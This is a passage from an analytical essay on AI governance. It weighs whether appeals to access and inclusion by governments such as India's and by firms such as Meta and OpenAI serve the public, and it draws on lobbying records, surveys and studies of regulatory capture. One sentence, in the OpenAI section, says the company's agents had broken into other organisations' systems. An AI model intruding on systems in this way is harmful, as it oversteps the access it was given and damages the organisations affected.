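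This charitable reading does not easily explain the Delhi declaration. India's own committee had warned about loss of control in November, yet the text India sponsored in February does not mention it. The United States might well have accepted a vague sentence about risk in a voluntary text, so India may not have had to leave the subject out to win American support. The reading also doesn't explain why a country that can procure tens of thousands of chips took so long to get a small institute working.

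On the less charitable reading, India talked about inclusion to attract capital and keep rules away while it built its own industry. This fits the emphasis on investment and the government's wish for independence from foreign suppliers. According to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*, Krishnan warned that proprietary models could carry Indian data abroad and learn from it, and he wants India to develop every layer of the technology. A ministry with that aim has reason to help domestic developers whether or not poor farmers benefit.

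In February 2026 India imposed new duties on platforms to deal with deepfakes and other synthetic content, and eight months later it began to draft an AI law. A government that only wanted to avoid binding obligations would have done neither. A sceptic could answer that the most powerful models are foreign, so testing them would burden American and Chinese companies but not Indian start-ups. That may be true, but if India's refusal to legislate and its later decision to legislate both count as strategic, no Indian policy could contradict the sceptic's theory.

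The text of the law will be better evidence of the government's motive. If the government is mainly protecting its citizens, the duties should apply to Indian companies whose models reach the same level as foreign ones, and the state should accept limits on its own use of AI. If it is mainly protecting Indian industry, domestic developers are likely to get an exemption that has little to do with their models' risks.

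For now, India's conduct fits its claim to want wider access to AI at home. It is not yet clear whether India also champions the rest of the Global South, as it claims. It has offered other countries its guidelines as an example, but sharing a document doesn't require India to give anything up. Reserving some of its cheap chips for researchers in Nepal or Kenya would be much better evidence.

### Measuring resistance across 135 countries

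The claim that poorer countries resist binding rules needs evidence from many more of them than India, which is unusually powerful. *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), by Cai and Guan of Fudan University in Shanghai, groups India with Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as states that want to shape rules of their own. It places most African states in a separate group that puts development first.

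The best available data come from the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). Researchers in 135 countries looked for government laws, policies and strategies on 17 topics, such as children's rights, transparency, safety and public procurement, and recorded whether each was binding. The data cover November 2023 to September 2025. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry funded the work, and governments did not decide whether their countries took part.

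| Measure | Global South | Global North |
|---|---|---|
| Average topics covered, first edition | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Average topics covered, second edition | 4.7 | 11.1 |
| Share of covered topics with binding rules | 22% | 58% |
| Binding topics per country, from the two rows above | about 1 | about 6 |
| Gains in enforceability between editions | 9 | 67 |
| The same gains without the EU's AI Act | 9 | 16 |

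The best-known result is that the Global North accounts for 67 of the 76 gains in enforceability. This figure exaggerates the difference, because 51 of the gains come from the EU's AI Act, which is counted separately for each member state and each topic. Without the Act, the North has 16 gains and the Global South has 9. The North still made roughly five times as many gains per country, since the index covers 37 countries in the North and 98 in the South.

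The figure of nine also can't include every new binding rule, because Adams and colleagues report that one Peruvian decree from September 2025 creates enforceable duties on 13 of the topics. Perhaps they count a gain only where a binding text replaced a voluntary one. The figure therefore doesn't mean that poorer countries made only nine binding rules in two years.

"Global South" here means the countries the UN classes as developing economies, which include Singapore, Saudi Arabia and China. Singapore is richer than most of Europe and could staff any regulator it wanted, but it has mostly chosen voluntary frameworks for AI. The averages therefore combine governments that prefer soft law with governments that can't manage anything more.

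Most of the 17 topics also have little to do with the frontier rules that critics object to. A country could score well by protecting workers and children without requiring anything of frontier developers. Between the two editions, 30 countries gained their first framework on AI safety and security, and 20 of them are outside Europe. Those 20 include Nigeria and Pakistan, whose speakers at the UN in 2026 were among the more suspicious of calls for caution. Many of these frameworks may be voluntary, but the governments evidently don't see AI safety as a concern only for rich countries.

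### Unwilling, unable or dependent

At least three things could explain why most AI rules in the Global South are voluntary. Governments may not want binding rules because they hope to attract investment and build local companies. They may lack the inspectors, lawyers and technical staff to enforce binding rules. Or they may depend so heavily on foreign companies that they don't dare impose obligations on them.

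Two forewords to the index disagree about this. Robert Opp, of the UN Development Programme, writes that poor results on implementation reflect a lack of money, infrastructure, technical skill and bargaining power, not a lack of ambition. Vilas Dhar, who runs an American foundation, rejects the idea that poorer countries simply need help to catch up. He thinks they have the legal skill but not the bargaining power, because they must regulate technologies they depend on and can't replace.

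A shortage of staff is a good explanation for what happens after a government adopts a framework. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for 45 per cent of frameworks in the Global South, against 55 per cent worldwide. It is a weaker explanation for why the frameworks are voluntary, because a parliament can pass a law that nobody is able to enforce. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people contest decisions that a computer made alone, and Kyrgyzstan's 2025 digital code lets them appeal against such decisions to a regulator or a court. Neither country has more regulatory capacity than India. Still, a conscientious government might decline to pass a law it couldn't enforce, and India's committee did mention limited capacity.

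Dependence on foreign AI has a similar problem as an explanation, since Peru is as dependent as its neighbours but passed binding rules anyway. The harder test will come if Peru tries to fine a large American company and the company threatens to leave. The EU's experience gives Dhar some support. Most of its members have no frontier developer and depend on American models, but together they form a market that companies don't want to lose. They also have well-staffed regulators, so the comparison can't show how much is due to bargaining power and how much to regulatory capacity.

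Unwillingness is the hardest cause to isolate, because a government that fears losing investors is both dependent and unwilling. An outside offer would help to separate them. If the government made its rules binding after other countries paid for inspectors, it probably lacked capacity before. If it acted only after its neighbours agreed to the same rules, it probably feared that companies would move to those countries. If it refused in both cases, it would look unwilling, and an analyst could reasonably ask whose interests it was protecting.

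### Peru, Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Peru's decree bans AI systems that manipulate people's decisions by deceptive means. It treats AI in employment, education and essential services as high-risk, and requires an assessment of the effects on human rights before anyone uses it. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since gone further by passing general AI laws, too late for the index to include. Kazakhstan's president signed its law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. Like the EU's law, Vietnam's sorts systems by risk and sets the strictest requirements for the riskiest, but it also provides money and other support for domestic AI companies.

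Vietnam's economy depends heavily on foreign investment, so its government had good reason to fear that a binding law would send companies to a neighbour. It decided that the risk was acceptable. That judgment may prove wrong, since systems already in use have at least a year to comply and the costs are not yet visible. But the decision shows that a developing country can want both investment and binding rules.

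These laws do not necessarily reflect concern for the public. Vietnam is a one-party state and Kazakhstan an authoritarian one, and both control what their citizens can say online. Duties to label or account for AI-generated material can protect people from fraud, but they can also help a government find its critics. Companies have to obey such laws, but the courts are unlikely to hold the state to them. Governments that are not authoritarian misuse AI too. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 governments had used systems posing unacceptable risks to rights, the rule of law or democracy, including those of India, the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

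Peru, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Ethiopia also endorsed the voluntary Delhi declaration while passing binding rules at home. Signing it is therefore not evidence that a government opposes binding obligations.

### The votes on autonomous weapons

A government might regulate AI at home and still object to binding international rules. The clearest test so far is the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. These weapons pose a different problem from the safety of commercial frontier models, but the campaign shows how poorer states respond to a proposed binding obligation on a dangerous use of AI.

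Many developing countries have led the campaign for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Belén, Costa Rica, and called for urgent negotiations on a treaty. West African governments made a similar call in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. Powerful states have been more reluctant. In December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, Mali and India voted against it, and China abstained. The United States voted in favour, although it opposed a treaty. The resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. More than 150 states supported further resolutions in 2024 and 2025, but in 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against.

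These votes contradict the idea that developing countries as a group resist binding rules on AI. They are weaker evidence that those countries would accept rules that required them to give something up. A treaty would mainly restrain the armed forces that are closest to using such weapons, and Costa Rica has no army. Smaller states would give up little and might become safer, so supporting a treaty is in their interest as well as a matter of principle.

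India's diplomats explained its vote by arguing that a binding treaty was premature and that the subject belonged in the existing Geneva talks on conventional weapons, where one state can block a decision. They did not argue that a treaty would keep AI from Indian farmers. India was protecting its freedom to arm itself, as the United States and Russia were. If India resists an international agreement on frontier models, its concern for development may therefore be only part of the reason.

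### What surveys can show

Governments often speak for their people. When an official says the public wants access to AI rather than restrictions, a survey can test that claim.

In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including India, Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89 per cent had at least some trust, compared with 44 per cent in the United States.

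Pew asked about confidence in the government, so these results, even combined, don't show that Indians are demanding an AI law. Someone who trusts the government to regulate well might want a strict law, or might have been content with its earlier decision not to pass one. The Pew result does suggest that Indian ministers would face little public distrust if they chose to legislate.

The Melbourne survey had more direct questions about regulation, but people answered it online, which is a serious limitation in the poorest countries. If 27 per cent of a country's people use the internet, the average for low-income countries, and 80 per cent of those users want AI regulated, national support could be anywhere from about 22 per cent, if nobody else agreed, to 95 per cent, if everyone else did. An online survey alone can't narrow that range, however many people answer it. Face-to-face interviews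 can, but they cost more, and people in authoritarian states may not feel free to criticise official policy to an interviewer.

The wording also matters, because most people will agree that a powerful technology needs rules when the question mentions no drawbacks. Neither the 70 per cent nor the 89 per cent figure measures whether people would accept getting a health service's AI tool six months later so that somebody could check it for dangerous errors. A survey would have to ask that to test the objection about drawbacks.

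A survey could show that a minister was wrong about what people want, though even a perfect one couldn't show whether a law would delay the tool or why he opposed it. An analyst who hears that the public opposes safety rules can ask which survey found this and what question people were asked. A minister without a survey can still defend his policy as the judgement of an elected government, but he can't present it as a finding about what his voters want.

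## Companies and the phrase "democratizing AI"

Many technology companies promise to "democratize AI", though unlike ministers, they can't point to an election to support a claim to speak for the public. They can then describe a rule they dislike as an attack on the people who would have benefited, including people in poorer countries. Whether that description is fair depends partly on what the company meant by "democratize".

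### Four meanings of the phrase

By early 2023 Stability AI, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face had all said they were democratizing AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI companies' uses of the phrase into four meanings.

Wider use means more people can use AI products. Microsoft, for example, promised to put AI into every application on every device. Wider development means more people can build or adapt AI. Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI, gave this as a reason for publishing the company's image generator, saying that nobody besides the Vietnamese knows what is best for people in Vietnam.

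Sharing profits means that the money AI earns reaches people outside the companies that own it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Governments could share the profits through taxes. Seger and colleagues also describe a "windfall clause", in which a company makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits once they pass a very large sum, such as 1 per cent of the world's annual economic output. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so at that threshold a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $1 trillion, which no company has ever achieved.

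Shared control means that the people AI affects can influence decisions about it, for example through a parliament, a regulator or an assembly of citizens chosen by lot.

| Meaning | How a company could deliver it | What the company would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use | Offer a free or cheap chatbot | Little, if free users later pay or attract advertisers |
| Wider development | Publish model weights or lend computing power | Some sales, and control over copies of the model |
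| Shared profits | Pay more tax or make binding donations | Money |
| Shared control | Accept the decisions of a regulator, parliament or citizens' assembly | The final say |

A company can widen access to AI while resisting shared control over it. Suppose a developer gives every student in Ghana a free account. Ghana's parliament then considers a bill that would let a regulator suspend any chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The developer lobbies against the bill, saying it would take AI away from the students. The regulator could indeed interrupt the students' access, but so could the developer, by raising the price or leaving the country. The developer is asking to remain the only one who can. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) compares this kind of access to a lease, because the owner keeps control of what people use.

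Wider access can also conflict with shared control, since people who had a say might choose to restrict some systems. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people need such a tool, but someone could use it to find new poisons, so the public might prefer to restrict it to licensed researchers and make the resulting medicines widely available. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues recall a 1950s science kit that let children experiment with real uranium. They argue that when Meta described releasing a large language model as democratizing AI, it meant only that more people could have the model.

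Academics use the phrase this way too. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) cites earlier AI research that defined democratization by affordability and accessibility. Seger and colleagues suggest that anyone who means only this should say "broad accessibility". One of them worked at Google DeepMind, which keeps its most capable models closed. The conclusion that restricting access can be democratic suits such a company, but that doesn't make the drug example any weaker.

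Some companies have experimented with shared control. Meta has run deliberative forums on difficult policy questions, and OpenAI and Anthropic have funded projects that let members of the public help choose rules for a model's behaviour. These projects can produce better rules, but the company keeps the final say because it still decides which questions to ask and whether to follow the answers.

### What open-weight models give people

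Access can be valuable even when the company keeps control and profits from it. A student with a good free AI tutor learns more whether or not she influences its design. Seger and colleagues point out that chatbots can help people with little education write a formal complaint, and can offer medical advice to people who live far from a doctor.

Open-weight models offer more than a chatbot does. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) explains that they let developers examine, reuse and build on systems that larger organisations paid for. Some projects also let outsiders help make the model. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world helped develop BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, in a project coordinated by Hugging Face and funded by the French government. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a firm that has them has some protection against its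 supplier. The firm in Nairobi could keep answering shopkeepers in Swahili after the original developer raised its prices, changed its terms or closed.

This protection covers only existing models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) finds that open release spreads control over how people adapt and use a model but has much less effect on who leads frontier development, because a few large laboratories still have most of the computing power, data and skilled staff. Open release can strengthen the original developer, which can put outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. The developer's early choices, such as which languages to include in the training data, also affect everything others build on the model.

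*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research which found that closed models have 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue, although open models cost about a sixth as much to run. It takes these figures as a sign that openness has not produced meaningful access. The revenue figure is poor evidence for this. If both figures describe the same market, open models have 20 per cent of the usage and 5 per cent of the revenue, so their users pay much less per unit of use, as one would expect if access were cheap. The usage figure is more worrying, because if most people choose closed models when open ones are much cheaper, something besides price must be holding them back, perhaps the quality of open models or a lack of the skills and equipment to run them.

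"Open" can also mean several things. A developer might publish the weights, the training code and the data, or only the weights, with limits on who may use them. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses the term "open washing" for selective disclosure that improves a company's reputation without letting outsiders reproduce the model or hold anyone accountable. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* argues that powerful companies are using loose claims about openness to influence policy, and that these claims often distract from how concentrated the industry is.

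The definition of "open source" has legal consequences. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that Google asked the EU in 2021 to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation. The final law exempts free and open-source systems, except in high-risk uses and a few other cases. Meta calls its Llama models open source, and many journalists have repeated the term, but critics dispute it. A company that persuades a regulator to accept its own definition can have fewer legal duties without becoming more transparent.

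### Evidence that companies leave

Analysts can use the same record sheet for a company as for a government or a researcher, but the evidence about a company's conduct comes from different sources.

The most direct comparison is between what a company says in public and what its lobbyists ask for in private. Lobbying registers show who employs lobbyists and roughly what they discuss, but seldom what they say. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, a newsletter commentary, counted about thirty Meta lobbyists and reported that IBM had around ten working full-time on AI. Those numbers show that both companies cared about the result, as any company facing a new law would. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, relied on anonymous interviews with experts because so little about industry influence is public.

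Formal submissions are easier to use than speeches, in which a company may promise AI for all humanity. When a company signs a letter to a legislative committee, it has to say which clause should change, so an analyst can work out who would escape a duty if the legislators agreed.

Companies also speak through groups they fund. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, includes companies, universities and non-profits, and campaigns for open AI. The Transformer commentary calls it little more than a lobbying operation. That claim is too strong without evidence that the other members disagree with what the alliance says. As with the tobacco growers' association, the analyst should check whether the group has ever taken a position that its main funders disliked.

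Finally, the analyst can check whether a company continues to provide access after doing so no longer benefits the company. Facebook withdrew Free Basics within days of losing the right to choose its content. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, a subscription it sold there for ₹399 a month. The first free years ended in November 2026, so observers can now see what the company offers people who cannot pay. A company may have good reasons to withdraw access. *AI Narrative Breakdown* quotes an early OpenAI message saying that as the technology advanced "it will make sense to start being less open". OpenAI has since kept its best models closed, though in 2025 it published the weights of two smaller ones.

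### Open-weight developers against SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, report serious incidents and have a way to shut down any covered model they controlled. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care and caused a catastrophe.

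Meta told Wiener that the bill would endanger the open-source models on which start-ups and small businesses rely. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in many AI companies, said it was defending "Little Tech" against rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote that they were worried about "the innovation economy of California", according to the AI Now Institute, an American research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Like the cost claim about poorer countries, these arguments held that a rule for a few large companies would hurt the small developers who depend on them, though they mostly concerned American entrepreneurs and researchers.

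That harm was possible because Meta might stop publishing models if it could be liable for what others did with modified versions, and a firm in Nairobi would then lose its supplier. The bill would not have imposed duties on such a firm directly. Under the final version, someone who modified a covered model would have become responsible for it only after spending $10 million, nearly 10,000 times what the Nairobi firm spent.

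Yew and Judge quote the AI Alliance's request for "discrete open-source exceptions throughout the bill". The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million, so the exceptions would mainly have benefited large companies that published their models, such as Meta. A narrower request could have dealt with the stated harm, for example by asking that developers not be liable for dangerous abilities that somebody else adds. The exceptions would also have removed duties that the original developer could fulfil before publishing a model, such as testing it.

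Wiener changed the bill several times. He limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, added the $10 million threshold for those who modify models, and in August 2024 dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models. The critics' responses to these changes help test their stated objections. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the August amendments as window dressing. Anthropic, which had asked for changes in July, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

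The AI Now Institute accuses Anthropic of wavering and delaying before giving hedged support. Anthropic's behaviour also fits a simpler account, in which it named the clauses it disliked, many were changed, and it then supported the bill. An analyst would want critics to do this whether they are sincere or strategic, because it gives legislators something to negotiate about.

Andreessen Horowitz kept fighting the bill after it had exempted small developers from nearly every duty, which does not fit the firm's claim to be defending them. Its conduct does fit another principle it had stated, that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate how models are built. Someone can hold that view sincerely, but it would apply equally to a company with a billion-dollar model, so appealing to small developers adds little to the argument.

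Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to industry pressure. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and left out smaller ones that people might use in dangerous ways. He signed SB 53 a year later, which is some evidence that he meant this objection, though that law also relies on size.

Open-weight developers and their investors have since begun spending on elections. Birhane, Angius and colleagues report in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have backed a campaign to elect politicians who favour the industry, with pledges of tens of millions of dollars. They describe one fund, but Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman support Leading the Future, while Meta set up its own. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose as its first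 target Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. That law's heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, so "Little Tech" had almost nothing to fear from the law itself. An investor might still oppose it out of fear that every state will write a different law, or because it hopes its own start-ups will grow that large.

Meta still argues for openness. In August 2026 it released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the American government to lower barriers to open models, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. The release helps people who could not have trained the model themselves, whatever its effect on Meta's business.

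### Lobbying over Brazil's AI bill

A foreign company cannot easily tell Brazilian senators that their own AI bill is a rich-country agenda. The Senate passed the general AI bill in December 2024, after more than a year and a half of hearings and redrafting. The bill follows the EU in sorting uses of AI by risk, but Brazilian jurists drafted it and Brazilian legislators amended it, so the claim that Brazilians had no say in it is weak. Opponents had to rely on the claim that the bill would slow Brazil's development.

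This was a fair worry for some companies. The bill covers uses of AI as well as large models, so a Brazilian start-up that scores loan applicants would have direct duties even if its model were tiny. The National Confederation of Industry, which represents Brazilian manufacturers, asked senators for lighter rules, arguing that heavy ones would hold back local firms. Its members would gain from lighter rules, but they would also suffer much of the harm it described if the rules were heavy.

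The large platforms, by contrast, wanted the algorithms that social networks use to select and recommend posts taken off the bill's high-risk list. An earlier draft had included them, which would have required the networks to assess and document the algorithms' effects. Senators removed them a few days before the vote. Few Brazilian start-ups run a social network, so the change did little for local development and mostly helped foreign companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok.

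But the argument that won this change was about liberty. Opposition senators said that treating these algorithms as high-risk would open the way to censorship, and many of them had objected to platform regulation for years. An analyst looking for inclusion and development rhetoric could therefore have missed the most valuable concession in the bill. It is easier to start from the amendment, ask who benefits, and then look for the reasons people gave.

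The senators kept a rule that developers must pay for the copyrighted works they use to train commercial models. Technology companies argue that these payments would discourage investment in Brazilian AI, and they may be right. But the money would go to Brazilian musicians, writers and news organisations, so companies that promised to bring AI to Brazilians have used an argument about wider development to resist sharing profits with some of them. The Chamber of Deputies, which could remove the payments, had not voted on the bill by the end of 2025.

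### What OpenAI said in Delhi and what it filed

OpenAI is a useful company to check because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised more than wider use. Seger and colleagues quote him as wanting the "benefits of, access to, and governance of" artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work) to be widely and fairly shared. Of the three, only sharing governance would require OpenAI to give something up.

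At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Altman argued that spreading AI widely was safer than concentrating it in one company or country. He also said the world might need an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. At the same summit, frontier developers voluntarily pledged to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. Testing in more languages is close to what Orembo asks for, and it would help most if the developers published the results, including the bad ones, so that a health ministry could see which model fails in Hausa.

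OpenAI was less willing to share control in its earlier submissions. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that regulation was "essential". That year, in a filing that Yew and Judge cite, the company asked government to focus on improving the "nascent" science of testing AI. Fifteen months after Altman's testimony, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the national government rather than individual states. This position is reasonable because frontier models cross state borders and national security is a national responsibility. In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for a national AI plan, which gave OpenAI a chance to propose those rules. In its submission that March, OpenAI asked for relief from the states' AI bills and offered a voluntary partnership with the national government.

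OpenAI's conduct from 2024 to early 2025 therefore does not fit its stated wish for national regulation. It objected to a state's binding rules on the grounds that regulation should be national, then proposed non-binding national arrangements. The change of president may explain some of this, since the new administration disliked AI regulation and OpenAI had little to gain by asking for rules it could not get. But it could have stayed silent about the state bills until national regulation was more likely.

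In the same submission, OpenAI asked to keep the three American chip tiers but let more countries into the top one if they committed to using AI in ways that gave their citizens more freedom. Countries such as Kenya or Brazil might have benefited. OpenAI would have benefited too, because it wants to build data centres and sell services abroad, so the request is weak evidence of its motives. But it shows that a company can ask for something that would help poorer countries when that also serves its own interests.

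In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This is evidence against the view that OpenAI uses every argument to avoid binding obligations, because the rules would apply to OpenAI itself. In the same month, Altman also backed Amodei's call to slow down.

How much OpenAI gave up by making the call depends on details that a bill would have to settle. The call came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, when politicians were already investigating and some kind of rule had become more likely. A national law could also replace stronger state laws, leaving OpenAI with fewer duties. The call would be a strong signal if OpenAI supported a bill that left state laws in place or gave a regulator the power to stop a release, but a weak one if it supported only a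 bill that cancelled SB 53 and required companies to publish documents they already publish.

Even strong U.S. rules would share control mainly with Americans. An Indian who uses ChatGPT cannot vote for the members of Congress who would write them. She might still be safer, because she would be using the same model that passed a good test in California. But if Altman wants governance to be widely shared, the international body he mentioned in Delhi matters more than an American law. The analyst should look for a submission in which OpenAI says what powers that body should have over OpenAI.

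### How often companies use these arguments

The cases above are famous and may be unusual. In a June 2026 study, Birhane and colleagues looked for patterns in 100 news articles. They listed 27 tactics that can help an industry capture its regulators, from lobbying and political donations to ignoring existing law, and found 249 instances of them. In 49 of the articles, they also found at least one narrative that justified such tactics.

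The most common narrative, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest, such as the danger of falling behind in an "AI race". Competitiveness appeared in 12. Birhane and colleagues had no separate category for access and inclusion. The closest was the idea that AI is a collective need which law should not hinder. This presumably appeared in fewer than 7 articles, since they list it among the less prevalent narratives, below one that appeared in 7.

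Companies may appeal to inclusion more often than these results suggest. The researchers searched for news about AI policy in the United States, the EU and Britain, around the time of the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. In Delhi or Brasília, a company has more reason to talk about poor farmers. The researchers' categories may also hide some examples. One company complained that local rules got in the way of its efforts to understand regional languages and cultures, which is an argument about inclusion, but they counted it as a complaint about inconsistent rules.

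The study does not measure how common capture is, as Birhane and colleagues state. They drew 25 of the 100 articles from a collection that researchers had compiled on regulation and capture, and the other 75 from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second, a difference that reflects how people chose the articles more than how companies behave. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers, they had identified exactly the same tactics in only 21 articles and no tactics in common in 35.

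Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a company can use this tactic and lobby hard without capture occurring if it fails or if the policy it wants doesn't harm the public interest. Most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. The experts mainly feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. One example they gave was the industry's attempt to widen the EU's open-source exemption and raise its compute thresholds.

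In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (November 2026) tested one theory of capture, in which companies gain control by supplying regulators with more technical information than anyone else can match. They collected public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from American federal agencies. After removing very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments, and they used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

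Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited roughly eight times as much research. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, but when they did, nearly two-thirds of it had not yet passed peer review. This fits poorly with the idea that companies flood regulators with evidence, at least through public comments.

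This does not rule out other kinds of influence. Tran and colleagues point out that companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did, so businesses may leave legal citations to them. A company that describes its own unpublished test results may also give a regulator a lot of information without citing anything.

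For a study of inclusion rhetoric, the larger gap is that Tran and colleagues counted citations but did not record positions, so their data cannot show whether a company that mentioned poorer countries went on to request an exemption. They also removed mass campaigns, so template messages like Facebook's in India would not have appeared in the results. Another team could use the same comments to find out how often businesses appeal to access or development and what they ask for when they do. That would let analysts estimate one of the likelihood ratios they now have to guess.

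### Safety language that helps companies avoid rules

Companies can use the language of safety for the same purpose. Yew and Judge use the term "anti-regulatory AI" for technologies that protect people, or appear to, while reducing the law's effect on the company. They adapt a distinction by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that people can respond to a burdensome law by arranging their conduct to avoid it or by trying to change it.

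End-to-end encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. It stops everyone except the sender and the recipient from reading messages, which protects users from criminals and spies. It also spares the company the expense of answering demands for their content. Google made a related point about a draft of the EU's AI Act. It wanted developers to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, and observed that these would make it difficult to show that training data met the Act's requirements or to give officials direct access to the data. That may well be technically correct, but a legislator would still want to know whether a company could choose such a technology because it made inspection difficult.

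Safety tests are Yew and Judge's main example of companies trying to change the law. Companies call their tests rigorous when they defend voluntary commitments, but say the science of testing is too new when legislators propose binding rules. Under these commitments, a developer promises stronger precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Amodei wrote to Wiener in 2024 that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that the two descriptions support each other, because more research makes voluntary testing look more credible while the need for more research delays the law.

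Both descriptions can be true. A test may be good enough to make a careful company pause but too crude to decide whether to fine it. If that is the real difficulty, a law could require developers to test and report while leaving the methods open to revision. SB 53 does roughly this by requiring large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Newsom signed it, which fits the reason it gave a year earlier. A company that called testing too immature for SB 1047 would need a different reason to oppose SB 53.

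The AI Now Institute criticises another California bill, SB 813, as a way for companies to certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate to avoid liability for harm. Under the bill's early text, state-approved private organisations would have certified the models. These organisations would probably have competed for developers' business, which would have given them a reason to be lenient. But independent certification might still have been stricter than no inspection, so the bill's value depended on who could punish a certifier that approved a dangerous model.

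Advocates of open models make a different accusation, that closed developers exaggerate AI's dangers to obtain licensing rules that would shut out competitors. Licensing could have this effect because a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small one. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some people who make this accusation. They name Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among those whose interests it seems to serve. Closed developers also have a commercial reason to accuse open-model advocates of hiding commercial motives.

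Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Encryption protects a journalist even if the company installed it to save money on court orders. When a company praises its own safety measures, an analyst can therefore respond much as they would when a company praises access, by asking whether it would accept a law that made the promise binding.
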